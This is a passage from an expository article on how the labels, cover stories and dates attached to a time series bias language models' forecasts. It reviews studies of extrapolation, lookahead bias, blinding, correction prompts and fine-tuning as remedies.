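The next result looks more like an effect of the story. For 500 combinations of a stock and a month, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o the previous 12 months as either a line chart of prices or a bar chart of returns, and asked for either next month's price or next month's return. Forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher with the return charts than with the price charts. The forecasts made with price charts fell below the stock's average past return.

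However, the two charts differed in format (line or bar) and in the numbers they showed, as well as in their labels. Tumen and Boduroglu identified the same problem in the experiment on people by Glaser and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues were following. A model that repeats the last price on a line chart predicts a return of 0%, which is below the past average for most stocks, even if it has no pessimistic belief about prices. Changing the wording of the question, which is closer to changing a label, had little effect. A proper control would show the same line chart twice and change only the axis title, from "share price" to "value of a quantity".

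In another test, the model received up to ten years of monthly returns for "a financial asset" and had to forecast the next month's return. The 485 usable forecasts averaged 2.00%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns in the prompts. Only three forecasts (0.62%) were negative. In the paper's September 2024 version, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) reported that 0.45% of nearly 10,000 forecasts were negative. They suggest that GPT-4o learned from its training that expected returns should not be negative.

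Such a belief would be a semantic prior, and a fairly sensible one, since few investors would hold a risky asset that they expected to lose money. It would also deserve some weight because past returns are noisy. Monthly returns in the sample typically had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, so even a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

But the rarity of negative forecasts is weak evidence of this belief. Fewer than 5% of the past averages were negative, so a model that repeated the average would also seldom predict a loss. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread as GPT-4o's 485 forecasts would put about 17 of them below zero. Only three were, which suggests a floor at zero, but that floor need not come from knowledge of finance.

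A floor also can't explain why the median forecast was 2.12% when the median past average was 1.29%. But GPT-4o wasn't optimistic about large gains. It put the 90th percentile of next month's return at 10.3% on average, compared with 14.1% in the past data.

The clearest error came when Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly stock return over the next ten years. The mean answer was 4.11%, which no reasonable belief about stocks supports. Earned every month, that return would multiply an investment by about 125 in a decade, whereas the past average of 1.38% would multiply it by about five.

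A tester could check whether the word "asset" is responsible by presenting the same returns as "monthly percentage changes in a quantity" and adding a version with every sign reversed. If the floor comes from beliefs about finance, the neutral story should remove it, and the reversed series should mostly produce negative forecasts. If the model still avoids negative numbers, it has a general upward tendency.

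### Simulated returns that call for different forecasts

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 12 monthly returns for the US stock market and asked whether the market would rise, stay level or fall over the next six months. They scored the answers 1, 0 and −1. The latest month's return had the largest coefficient, 9.17, although none of the past returns significantly predicted later returns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly, with coefficients of 10.64 and 12.04. Warning GPT-4o about extrapolation reduced its coefficient by about a third.

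The researchers then replaced the real returns with simulated ones that had different autocorrelations. The autocorrelation, ρ, is the share of one month's departure from the average that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.9, good months tend to follow good months. If it is −0.9, good and bad months tend to alternate. After a return one point above average, the total for the next six months should differ from its usual level by

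ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + ρ⁴ + ρ⁵ + ρ⁶ points.

GPT-4o's coefficients hardly followed this rule:

| Autocorrelation | Correct change in the six-month total | GPT-4o's coefficient for the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.2 | 5.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.43 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 6.58 |

The two columns use different scales because GPT-4o answered only with a direction. Its coefficient should still have been about zero in the middle row and slightly negative in the top row, but GPT-4o predicted that good months would continue even when the numbers zigzagged.

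The returns were simulated, so recall can't be the cause. But the numbers were labeled as stock returns in the prompt, and a strong assumption that rising markets keep rising would produce the same nearly constant coefficients as a general tendency to extrapolate.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, large models' forecasts of simulated series came close to the series' true persistence, which seems to contradict the result. But those models were given 40 values rather than 12 and predicted the next value rather than a six-month direction, so the disagreement doesn't show that the stock-market label made the difference. Running both tasks with and without the label would test whether it did.

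### The same statistics with a different date

A date can be part of a cover story too. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models figures for the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and asked them to forecast one of these about a year ahead. One prompt gave the true date of the figures, such as May 15, 2005. The other presented the same figures as current on February 15, 2030.

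Both prompts told the model to use no knowledge of the world after a cutoff date, apart from the figures supplied. The two tests use different cutoffs:

- **Fake date test I** sets the cutoff three years before the true date. The model should then have little relevant knowledge of current conditions under either date, so the forecasts should match. A difference suggests that it used information from after the cutoff, which is called lookahead bias.
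- **Fake date test II** sets the cutoff at the true date. The model may now use what people knew at the time, but it has no such background for 2030. If it passed test I, a difference comes from this background knowledge. If it failed test I, the cause could be background knowledge, lookahead bias or both.

Eliseev and Seleznev call the effect of background knowledge "context bias", though it does not necessarily make a forecast worse. They are concerned that a model tested on past years has more information about those years than it will have about the future, so the test overstates its accuracy.

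Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed both tests on all three variables. The researchers collected 100 forecasts from each prompt for 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025. In test I, the largest p-value for any model and variable was 0.008 after correction for the 80 comparisons. This shows only that the forecasts differed on at least one date, but they differed on many, especially around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, when the differences were largest. The differences also depended on the variable. In test II, Kimi-K2's interest-rate forecasts differed at the 5% level on all 20 dates from May 2015 to February 2020, while its inflation forecasts differed on 13 of them.

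Examples from test II show how large the effect can be. In May 2021, the interest rate was 0%, growth over the past year was 0.4% and inflation was 4.2%. Kimi-K2 gave these forecasts in single replies:

| Forecast | Figures dated May 2021 | Figures dated February 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Interest rate | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Inflation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The model treated weak growth as the start of a recovery from the pandemic when the date was 2021, citing vaccinations and government stimulus, but described a stagnating economy when the date was 2030. Anyone forecasting in May 2021 knew about the pandemic, so most of this difference could be a sensible use of the date. The inflation forecast shows no sign that the model recalled the actual figure, which was 8.3% in April 2022.

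Other replies do show recall. When Qwen3 forecast inflation from August 2008, its reply referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. The date's influence is harder to see in replies that appear to rely only on the numbers. Given the figures from November 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 often produced the argument that the low interest rate made recession a greater risk than inflation. When the same figures were dated 2030, its replies treated inflation as the greater risk.

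Failing test I doesn't prove lookahead bias, because a model might respond to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the cutoff at August 2025 and moving the date forward as far as 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they did between the real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but large differences remained when the real and fake dates fell in the same month. A model might also mistake the stated current date for the cutoff. The results are also limited as evidence about trend extrapolation, because each prompt gave only one value of each variable, which left the models no trend to continue.

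### Recall, beliefs about the domain and habit

A model that predicts a rise after a rising series may remember what actually happened. It may instead believe that this kind of quantity keeps rising, or it may continue any recent movement regardless of what the numbers measure. The forecasts can look identical, but the three causes respond differently to changes in the test:

| Change to the test | Recall of the outcome | Belief about the domain | General habit |
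|---|---|---|---|
| Use data from after the model's training | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Simulate the numbers but keep the label | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Keep the numbers but use a neutral story | Effect may weaken | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
| Keep the numbers but use a contrary story | Effect may weaken | Forecast moves toward the new story | Effect remains |
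| Keep the numbers but change the date | Effect changes | Effect changes if the belief concerns that period | Effect remains |

The entries for recall under a neutral or contrary story are uncertain because a model can sometimes recognize a series without its name. Several causes can also act at once, and an effect would then shrink rather than disappear.

Recall of training data is the easiest cause to test for. Chen and colleagues created new stock-ranking contests using periods before and after the end of 2023, which they treat as the end of GPT-4o's training. The coefficient for the latest week was 23.30 in the earlier contests and 25.62 in the later ones, so recall can't explain most of the extrapolation. Gao and colleagues add that a model that recalled actual returns should make profitable forecasts rather than mistaken extrapolations.

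*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) checks for recall in other ways. One check compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training ended, when only GPT-4o could have been trained on the outcomes. GPT-4o is also more capable, so its lead suggests recall only if the lead grows in that period. Another check builds a portfolio entirely from the currency returns that the model can recall, as a benchmark for how much of its apparent skill could come from memorization.

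Separating a model's beliefs about a quantity from its habits of extrapolation requires changing the label while keeping the numbers the same. The two experiments that come closest to this had different results. Calling returns cash flows changed almost nothing, while moving the same statistics from 2021 to 2030 changed a growth forecast by almost five points. These results are compatible, since "cash flow" and "return" may suggest much the same future to a model, whereas 2021 identifies a particular recovery.

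A decisive experiment would present each series of simulated weekly changes under four labels and ask for numeric forecasts instead of ranks. The labels would be the original "stock returns", a neutral "changes in a quantity", "changes in subscribers to a new service", which suggests that a rise will continue, and "changes in a shop's inventory", which suggests that it will reverse because firms control their inventory levels. Suppose the model's forecasts repeat 39% of the latest change under the stock label. If they also repeat 39% under the neutral label, the stock label adds nothing to the model's general tendency to extrapolate. If they repeat only 10% under the neutral label, the stock label accounts for the other 29 points.

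The inventory label matters most because a model that has learned that stock returns continue may predict the same for an unnamed quantity. Before the main test, the tester should ask the model what usually happens to each quantity in the week after a rise. If it predicts that inventories will keep rising too, the inventory label can't show whether the model extends a stock trend because of what it has learned about stocks or because it tends to extend any trend.

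## Reducing the influence of the story

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore what the series measures, to work like a statistician, or to watch for a particular bias. Most tests of such instructions target extrapolation in general rather than the cover story, so they show how much an instruction can change a forecast but not whether it removes the story's effect.

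### Telling the model to forecast differently

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, to use a statistical model, or to recognize and avoid behavioral biases. With their most effective prompt, GPT-4o first reflected on the main insights of Greenwood and Shleifer, who studied how investors expect recent returns to continue, and then used those insights to rewrite the prompt. This reduced the excess extrapolation by roughly 30%, but GPT-4o still extrapolated significantly with every prompt. According to Markus' Academy, pointing the model to research on optimism did little to reduce the optimism of its return forecasts.

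Gao and colleagues tried two additions to their prompts for Qwen3-32B. One was the sentence "You are a sophisticated rational investor," and the other was a paragraph defining extrapolation bias, with an instruction to avoid it. The simulated-series columns below show how strongly forecast revisions overshot, where 0 is ideal. The last column shows how much of the latest month's stock return the model carried into its forecast.

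| Prompt | Simulated series, pure noise | Simulated series, random walk | Stock returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| Rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warning about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |

The warning cut the weight on the latest stock return by 41%, but it changed the coefficient by only 4% on pure noise, where the overreaction was worst. A forecaster who had understood the warning would have made the largest change on pure noise, because its past values do not help predict future ones.

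The investor sentence is itself a small cover story, since it suggests that the numbers are about investing. It made no clear difference to extrapolation from the simulated series, which had no domain, and slightly increased extrapolation from stock returns. Anyone who gives a model a role to make it more careful should check that the role doesn't introduce new expectations.

An instruction to disregard knowledge can fail completely. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, but told it to use no information from after 2010. When this restriction appeared only in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, it had no visible effect. GPT-4o correctly judged whether growth was above 2.5% for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010, compared with 97.6% of the earlier ones. When the user's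 message repeated the restriction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its accuracy on the rest fell to 69%. This fall doesn't prove that the model had stopped using what it knew, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, it could have been imitating a forecaster who lacked the knowledge.

With a cover story, it is easier to check whether the instruction worked, because the forecast under a neutral story shows what the model does without the description. Suppose a model forecasts 118 for step 15 under the neutral story and 110 when the numbers are described as print subscribers. If it forecasts 112 when the prompt adds "Ignore what the numbers measure", the instruction has removed only a quarter of the 8-point shift. But a user who has the neutral forecast can use it directly and doesn't need the instruction.

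### Hiding the story from the model

Blinding replaces names and descriptions with neutral codes before the model sees the data. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, developed a protocol for it while using Claude to rank genes as possible targets for cancer drugs. Claude's rankings mixed the supplied data with what it had learned about famous genes, and a single answer didn't show how much came from each. The protocol has six steps:

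1. Find the columns whose entries the model may know from training, such as gene names or stock symbols.
2. Give each name a random code, such as Gene_088, and use the same code wherever that name appears.
3. Look for values that could reveal the name anyway, and rescale them, group them into ranges or drop them.
4. Shuffle the rows and write the prompt, keeping the column headings and units.
5. Send the blinded prompt and a matching open prompt to the same model in separate new sessions, and compare the answers.
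6. Translate the codes back into names.

Step 3 takes the most judgment because the remaining details can reveal what a code stands for. A gene mutated in 42% of colorectal cancers is recognizable as KRAS even when a code replaces its name, and market value and sector together are enough to identify most of the largest companies.

Adapting the protocol to a time series requires keeping the rows in order and removing the headings, units and dates, because these make up most of a series' cover story. Rescaling can hide familiar values. Multiplying the newspaper series by 3.7 turns 88 into 325.6 and 111 into 410.7, and dividing a forecast of 436.6 by 3.7 converts it back to 118. Multiplication preserves percentage growth, whereas adding a constant would change it. Both prompts should use the rescaled numbers, which are still plausible for a newspaper.

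Some clues to the domain are part of the numeric pattern itself. A cycle of seven steps suggests days of the week, and a peak at every twelfth step suggests December sales. Removing such a cycle would hide the domain but also spoil the forecast.

In Cuccarese's main test, Claude chose the 20 best targets from 100 genes for each of four cancers. The blinded and open lists overlapped by 84% on average, so about three of the 20 genes changed. Both lists included every candidate gene that approved drugs already target. With its name visible, KRAS rose from fifth to first for colorectal cancer, and Claude justified this by citing existing drugs that weren't in the data. In another test, Claude picked the 20 most attractive shares from the S&P 500 using financial ratios. Over five runs, the blinded and open lists had 13 shares in common on average.

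Both tests involved ranking, not extrapolation, so they don't show how far a label would move a trend forecast. The overlaps may also exaggerate the effect of names on rankings. For each cancer, Cuccarese compared the list from one blinded run with the list from one open run, but lists from two blinded runs would probably differ a little too.

Cuccarese also concludes that names matter more when the data are ambiguous, as one would expect from a Bayesian forecaster, but four single comparisons are too few to establish this pattern. The overlap was 90% for a leukemia in which the data separated the genes clearly, and 75% for a brain cancer in which they didn't. It was also 90% for colorectal cancer, though the signal there was only moderate.

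### What blinding loses and what it fails to hide

A description can help a model interpret numbers correctly, and blinding removes that help. For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs may mean deeper trouble at a failing retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology firm, and the two announcements look the same when the company's name is hidden.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used this example to explain their results. They had GPT-4o-mini read companies' conference call transcripts and estimate the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company's credit. The model also read two anonymized versions of each call. One replaced names, numbers, places and similar details with placeholders. For the other, a language model masked such details and paraphrased the rest.

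Estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades over the next twelve months better than those from either anonymized version. When the researchers included both the original and anonymized estimates in one regression, the anonymized ones added no significant predictive power. The calls and the downgrades all came after the model's training data ended, so the outcomes could not have been in that data. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini gave similar results.

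Wu and colleagues then restored one type of detail at a time. Restoring either numbers or the names of companies and people recovered much more of the lost information than restoring places or other details. To find out how the placeholders caused the loss, they asked the model to score ten credit-risk factors and quote its evidence for each. About 41% of the loss arose because the model no longer quoted a piece of evidence or quoted a different passage, and the other 59% because it scored the same passage differently.

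Blinding a series should do less harm than this, because the numbers remain. It can still make forecasts worse, because a forecaster who doesn't know that a series is a percentage has no reason to expect it to stop at 100. The harm is probably greatest for short series, since in Ma and colleagues' tables true variable names helped most when the prompt contained few examples.

Anonymization can also fail to hide a company's identity. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o conference calls with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. GPT-4o identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies, and in 31% of calls by small ones. It named the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls, but for no more than 7% of those by the other six technology giants in the test. It identified companies less often from shorter texts. From a single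 masked headline, it identified companies in the largest size group 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

A few numbers contain fewer clues to their source than a transcript does, and a newly simulated series has no real source to identify. Famous real series are riskier because a model may recognize them without a label. GPT-4o, for example, could recall the US unemployment rate for each month from 1990 to September 2023 with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. Asking the model to name the blinded series can show that the blinding failed, but a wrong answer doesn't show that it worked, because the model may still use a vaguer association with the period or the type of quantity.

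### Leaving the numbers to a statistical forecaster

Another approach keeps the story but uses the language model only to correct an existing forecast. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) produced the numbers with a separate forecaster, then prompted a language model to change only the parts that the accompanying text was relevant to. The language model corrected either the middle forecast or each of the possible future paths the forecaster had generated.

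The researchers combined these two versions with three forecasters and 17 language models and tested them on the 71 tasks of the Context is Key benchmark. For 13 of the 17 models, the best correction prompt beat direct prompting, in which the language model writes the whole forecast itself. Errors fell by up to 50%. GPT-5.2's score improved from 0.271 to 0.167 (lower is better).

The count of 13 favors correction because correction had six chances to beat each language model's single direct forecast. The most successful combination, which corrected every path from Lag-Llama, a numbers-only forecasting model, beat direct prompting for 11 models. Direct prompting remained best for Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correction made little difference to the two models that already forecast best. Gemini scored 0.108 directly and 0.110 with its best correction, while Claude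 Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.114 to 0.110.

Since this benchmark rewards models for following the text, these gains aren't evidence of less bias. The main advantage of correction is that the user can see the adjustment. If a fitted line gives 119 for print subscribers at step 15 and the model changes this to 110, the user can accept the reduction of 9, limit it or reject it. Repeating the correction with a neutral story would show how much of the reduction is due to the word "print". But the model still has the story as input when it makes the correction, so it can give the story too much weight.

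Asking for an explanation is not a reliable safeguard. Ashok and colleagues also asked models to explain how the text should affect a forecast before making it. They counted a task as a success if the explanation was correct and the text reduced the error in the affected period by at least half. Even the best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded on only 75% of tasks. Models of all sizes sometimes gave a correct explanation and then failed to apply it, so a sensible comment about the decline of print is weak evidence that the forecast following it is sensible.

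*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language model further. In its system, LAFP, the language model never writes or edits a forecast value. A numbers-only model, either Chronos or TimesFM, divides the forecast period into windows and generates eight continuations for the next window. The language model decides whether the text is relevant to that window and, if so, ranks the eight. The numbers-only model then completes the forecast, and the language model scores it from 0 to 9 for consistency with the text. LAFP repeats this process 64 times, exploring higher-scoring branches more often.

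Nguyen and colleagues tested LAFP with four small language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On Context is Key, LAFP reduced the numbers-only model's error by 4% to 6% with Chronos and 1% to 4% with TimesFM. On Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs series from nine fields with written reports, the reduction was about 60% at best with Chronos and about 10% with TimesFM.

The 60% figure exaggerates the value of the text. In that comparison, Chronos alone produced one random path, while LAFP returned a highly rated path close to the middle of 64. If the outcome and a random forecast come independently from the same distribution with variance σ², the forecast's expected squared error is 2σ². A forecast at the distribution's mean has an expected squared error of σ². Choosing a central path could therefore remove about half of the error without using the text.

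When the researchers mixed misleading sentences from other tasks into the text, LAFP's error changed by about 2%, while the error of direct prompting rose by about 20%, or 29% when the model reasoned first. Ram and colleagues, whose system also leaves the final numbers to Chronos, found an 8% difference between truthful and misleading text. LAFP is stable partly because it uses the text so little. In the main results with Qwen2.5-7B and Chronos, it improved on the numbers-only forecast by only 5%, so a loss of 2% takes away roughly a third of the gain.

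The restriction can also waste a capable model's abilities. On Context is Key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.220 when it reasoned and wrote the forecast itself, better than LAFP's best score of 0.245. On Time-MMD, TimesFM did slightly better without the language model's ranking step. LAFP also needs about 105 language-model calls and one and a half to two minutes per forecast on Context is Key, whereas direct prompting needs one call.

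These results don't show whether LAFP is better than correction prompts. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because direct prompting of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.401 in Ashok and colleagues' tests and 0.267 in Nguyen and colleagues'. The methods do differ in how they limit a cover story's influence. If every path that the numbers-only model proposes for the newspaper lies between 110 and 127 at step 15, the word "print" cannot lower LAFP's forecast to 90. The same limit, which correction prompts don't have, would also prevent a justified forecast of zero if the newspaper had announced that it would close its print edition.

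### Retraining the model

Further training takes the most effort and usually requires access to the model's weights. An early example is symbol tuning, from 2023. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* describes training Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 text-classification datasets in which arbitrary words, numbers or strings replaced the original labels. Since the new labels had no useful meaning, the models had to learn each task from the examples.

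The tuned models followed flipped labels 26.5 to 34.0 percentage points more often on average, depending on model size, but their average accuracy on those labels was still not significantly better than guessing. They also got better at finding the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, although the training had included no such problems. Accuracy on these problems rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. But the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with meaningful labels, perhaps because it had learned to ignore useful knowledge.

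A forecasting version could attach randomly chosen cover stories to thousands of simulated series, so that only the numbers helped predict how each series continued. It would carry the same risk, since a model that learns to ignore random stories may also ignore true ones.

Gao and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-32B to forecast better. They used about 30,000 examples from the same kind of simulated series as in their tests, each paired with the best possible forecast. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights W<sub>0</sub> unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. A layer's output for an input x changes from W<sub>0</sub>x to W<sub>0</sub>x + BAx. The added parameters typically make up less than 1% of the model, and the training cost a few hundred dollars.

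On new series of this kind, the overreaction coefficients shrank to between −0.073 and −0.003, and none differed significantly from zero. For pure noise, the standard deviation of the one-step forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0, where the ideal is 0. This is a much larger improvement than either added prompt produced.

However, the coefficient can miss errors in two-step forecasts. It compares the error of the one-step forecast with the change from an earlier two-step forecast. If the one-step forecast is perfect, its error is pure noise and the coefficient is zero, however bad the two-step forecast was. When the series was pure noise, the retrained model's two-step forecasts should all have been zero, but they still averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1. Better one-step forecasts therefore don't guarantee better extrapolation over five or ten steps.

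The researchers separately trained the model on actual stock returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024. Training removed the extrapolation, as the coefficient on the latest month's return went from 0.394 to −0.120. Returns tended to reverse in the test period, but with a coefficient of only −0.048, so the retrained model predicted too much reversal. Its forecasts also became too optimistic, with the average rising from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%.

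Gao and colleagues call the method generalizable, but they trained and tested it within each setting. They don't report whether the model trained on simulated series extrapolated less from stock returns, or whether the model trained on stock returns extrapolated less from simulated series. It also isn't obvious that the effect should carry over, since a model trained on series that return to zero might wrongly predict that the steady growth of a newspaper's digital edition will level off.

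Akata and colleagues provide some evidence on transfer. They trained Qwen-3 models on smooth functions using supervised fine-tuning, where the model learned to reproduce the correct answers, and reinforcement learning, where it was rewarded more the closer its own answers were to the true value. Both methods reduced errors on new smooth functions, bringing them closer to the statistical ideal.

The two methods differed on jagged functions, which were not part of the training. Supervised training tended to worsen the Gaussian-process scores of the model's predictions for these functions, a sign that the model had become too specialized in smooth curves. Reinforcement learning improved predictions by similar amounts for smooth and jagged functions. It may therefore transfer better, but the evidence comes from synthetic functions that never had a cover story, and rough kernels can distort the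 scores.

The gains from training have carried over to list problems and to another type of synthetic function. None of these experiments kept a series the same while changing what it measured, so it is still unknown whether such training would reduce a story's influence on trends in new domains.

### Choosing between blinded and open forecasts

Most users can start by running the blinded and open prompts about ten times each and comparing the forecasts. If the blinded forecasts for step 15 average 118 and the open ones 110, both with a standard deviation of 3 between runs, the standard error of the difference is √(3²/10 + 3²/10) = 1.3. The gap of 8 is then about six times what random variation would typically produce, whereas a gap of 2 could easily be chance.

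A large gap between blinded and open answers is a warning that the forecast depends on the story, but it doesn't show which forecast is better. Cuccarese treats the gap as a sign of how much the model relied on its memory, but Wu and colleagues found that it can also mean blinding removed useful information. They measure the gap for each document as |A − ρR|, where R and A are the original and anonymized scores in standard units and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.8 and the original score is 1.5, the expected anonymized score is 1.2, so an actual score of 0.2 gives a gap of 1.0. The anonymized scores predicted downgrades less well when this gap was larger.

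The choice therefore depends on whether the story is true, how much the data reveal and which answer the user wants:

| Situation | Forecast to use |
|---|---|
| The user knows that the story is false or arbitrary | Blinded |
| The user wants to add knowledge of the domain later | Blinded |
| The story is true and the series is short or noisy | Open, or a weighted combination |
| The story is true and the series is long, with a stable trend | Blinded, though the two should nearly agree |
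| The story is true and suggests that a long trend may soon bend | Open, or a weighted combination |
| The text reports a specific future event | A statistical forecast with a separate, visible adjustment |

The model makes a blinded forecast and a forecast from the story alone, and the user combines them, choosing how much weight to give the story. In the newspaper example, the Bayesian weight of 0.16 would move the blinded forecast from 118 to about 113.5. The user still has to judge whether the model's expectation about print newspapers is accurate and how long the trend is likely to last.

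People who regularly forecast the same kind of quantity can save both forecasts each time and check which comes closer to the actual result, using only outcomes from after the model's training so that recall doesn't favor the open version. If the open forecast is closer for 15 of 20 unrelated series, its lead is unlikely to be luck, since 20 coin tosses give 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time.
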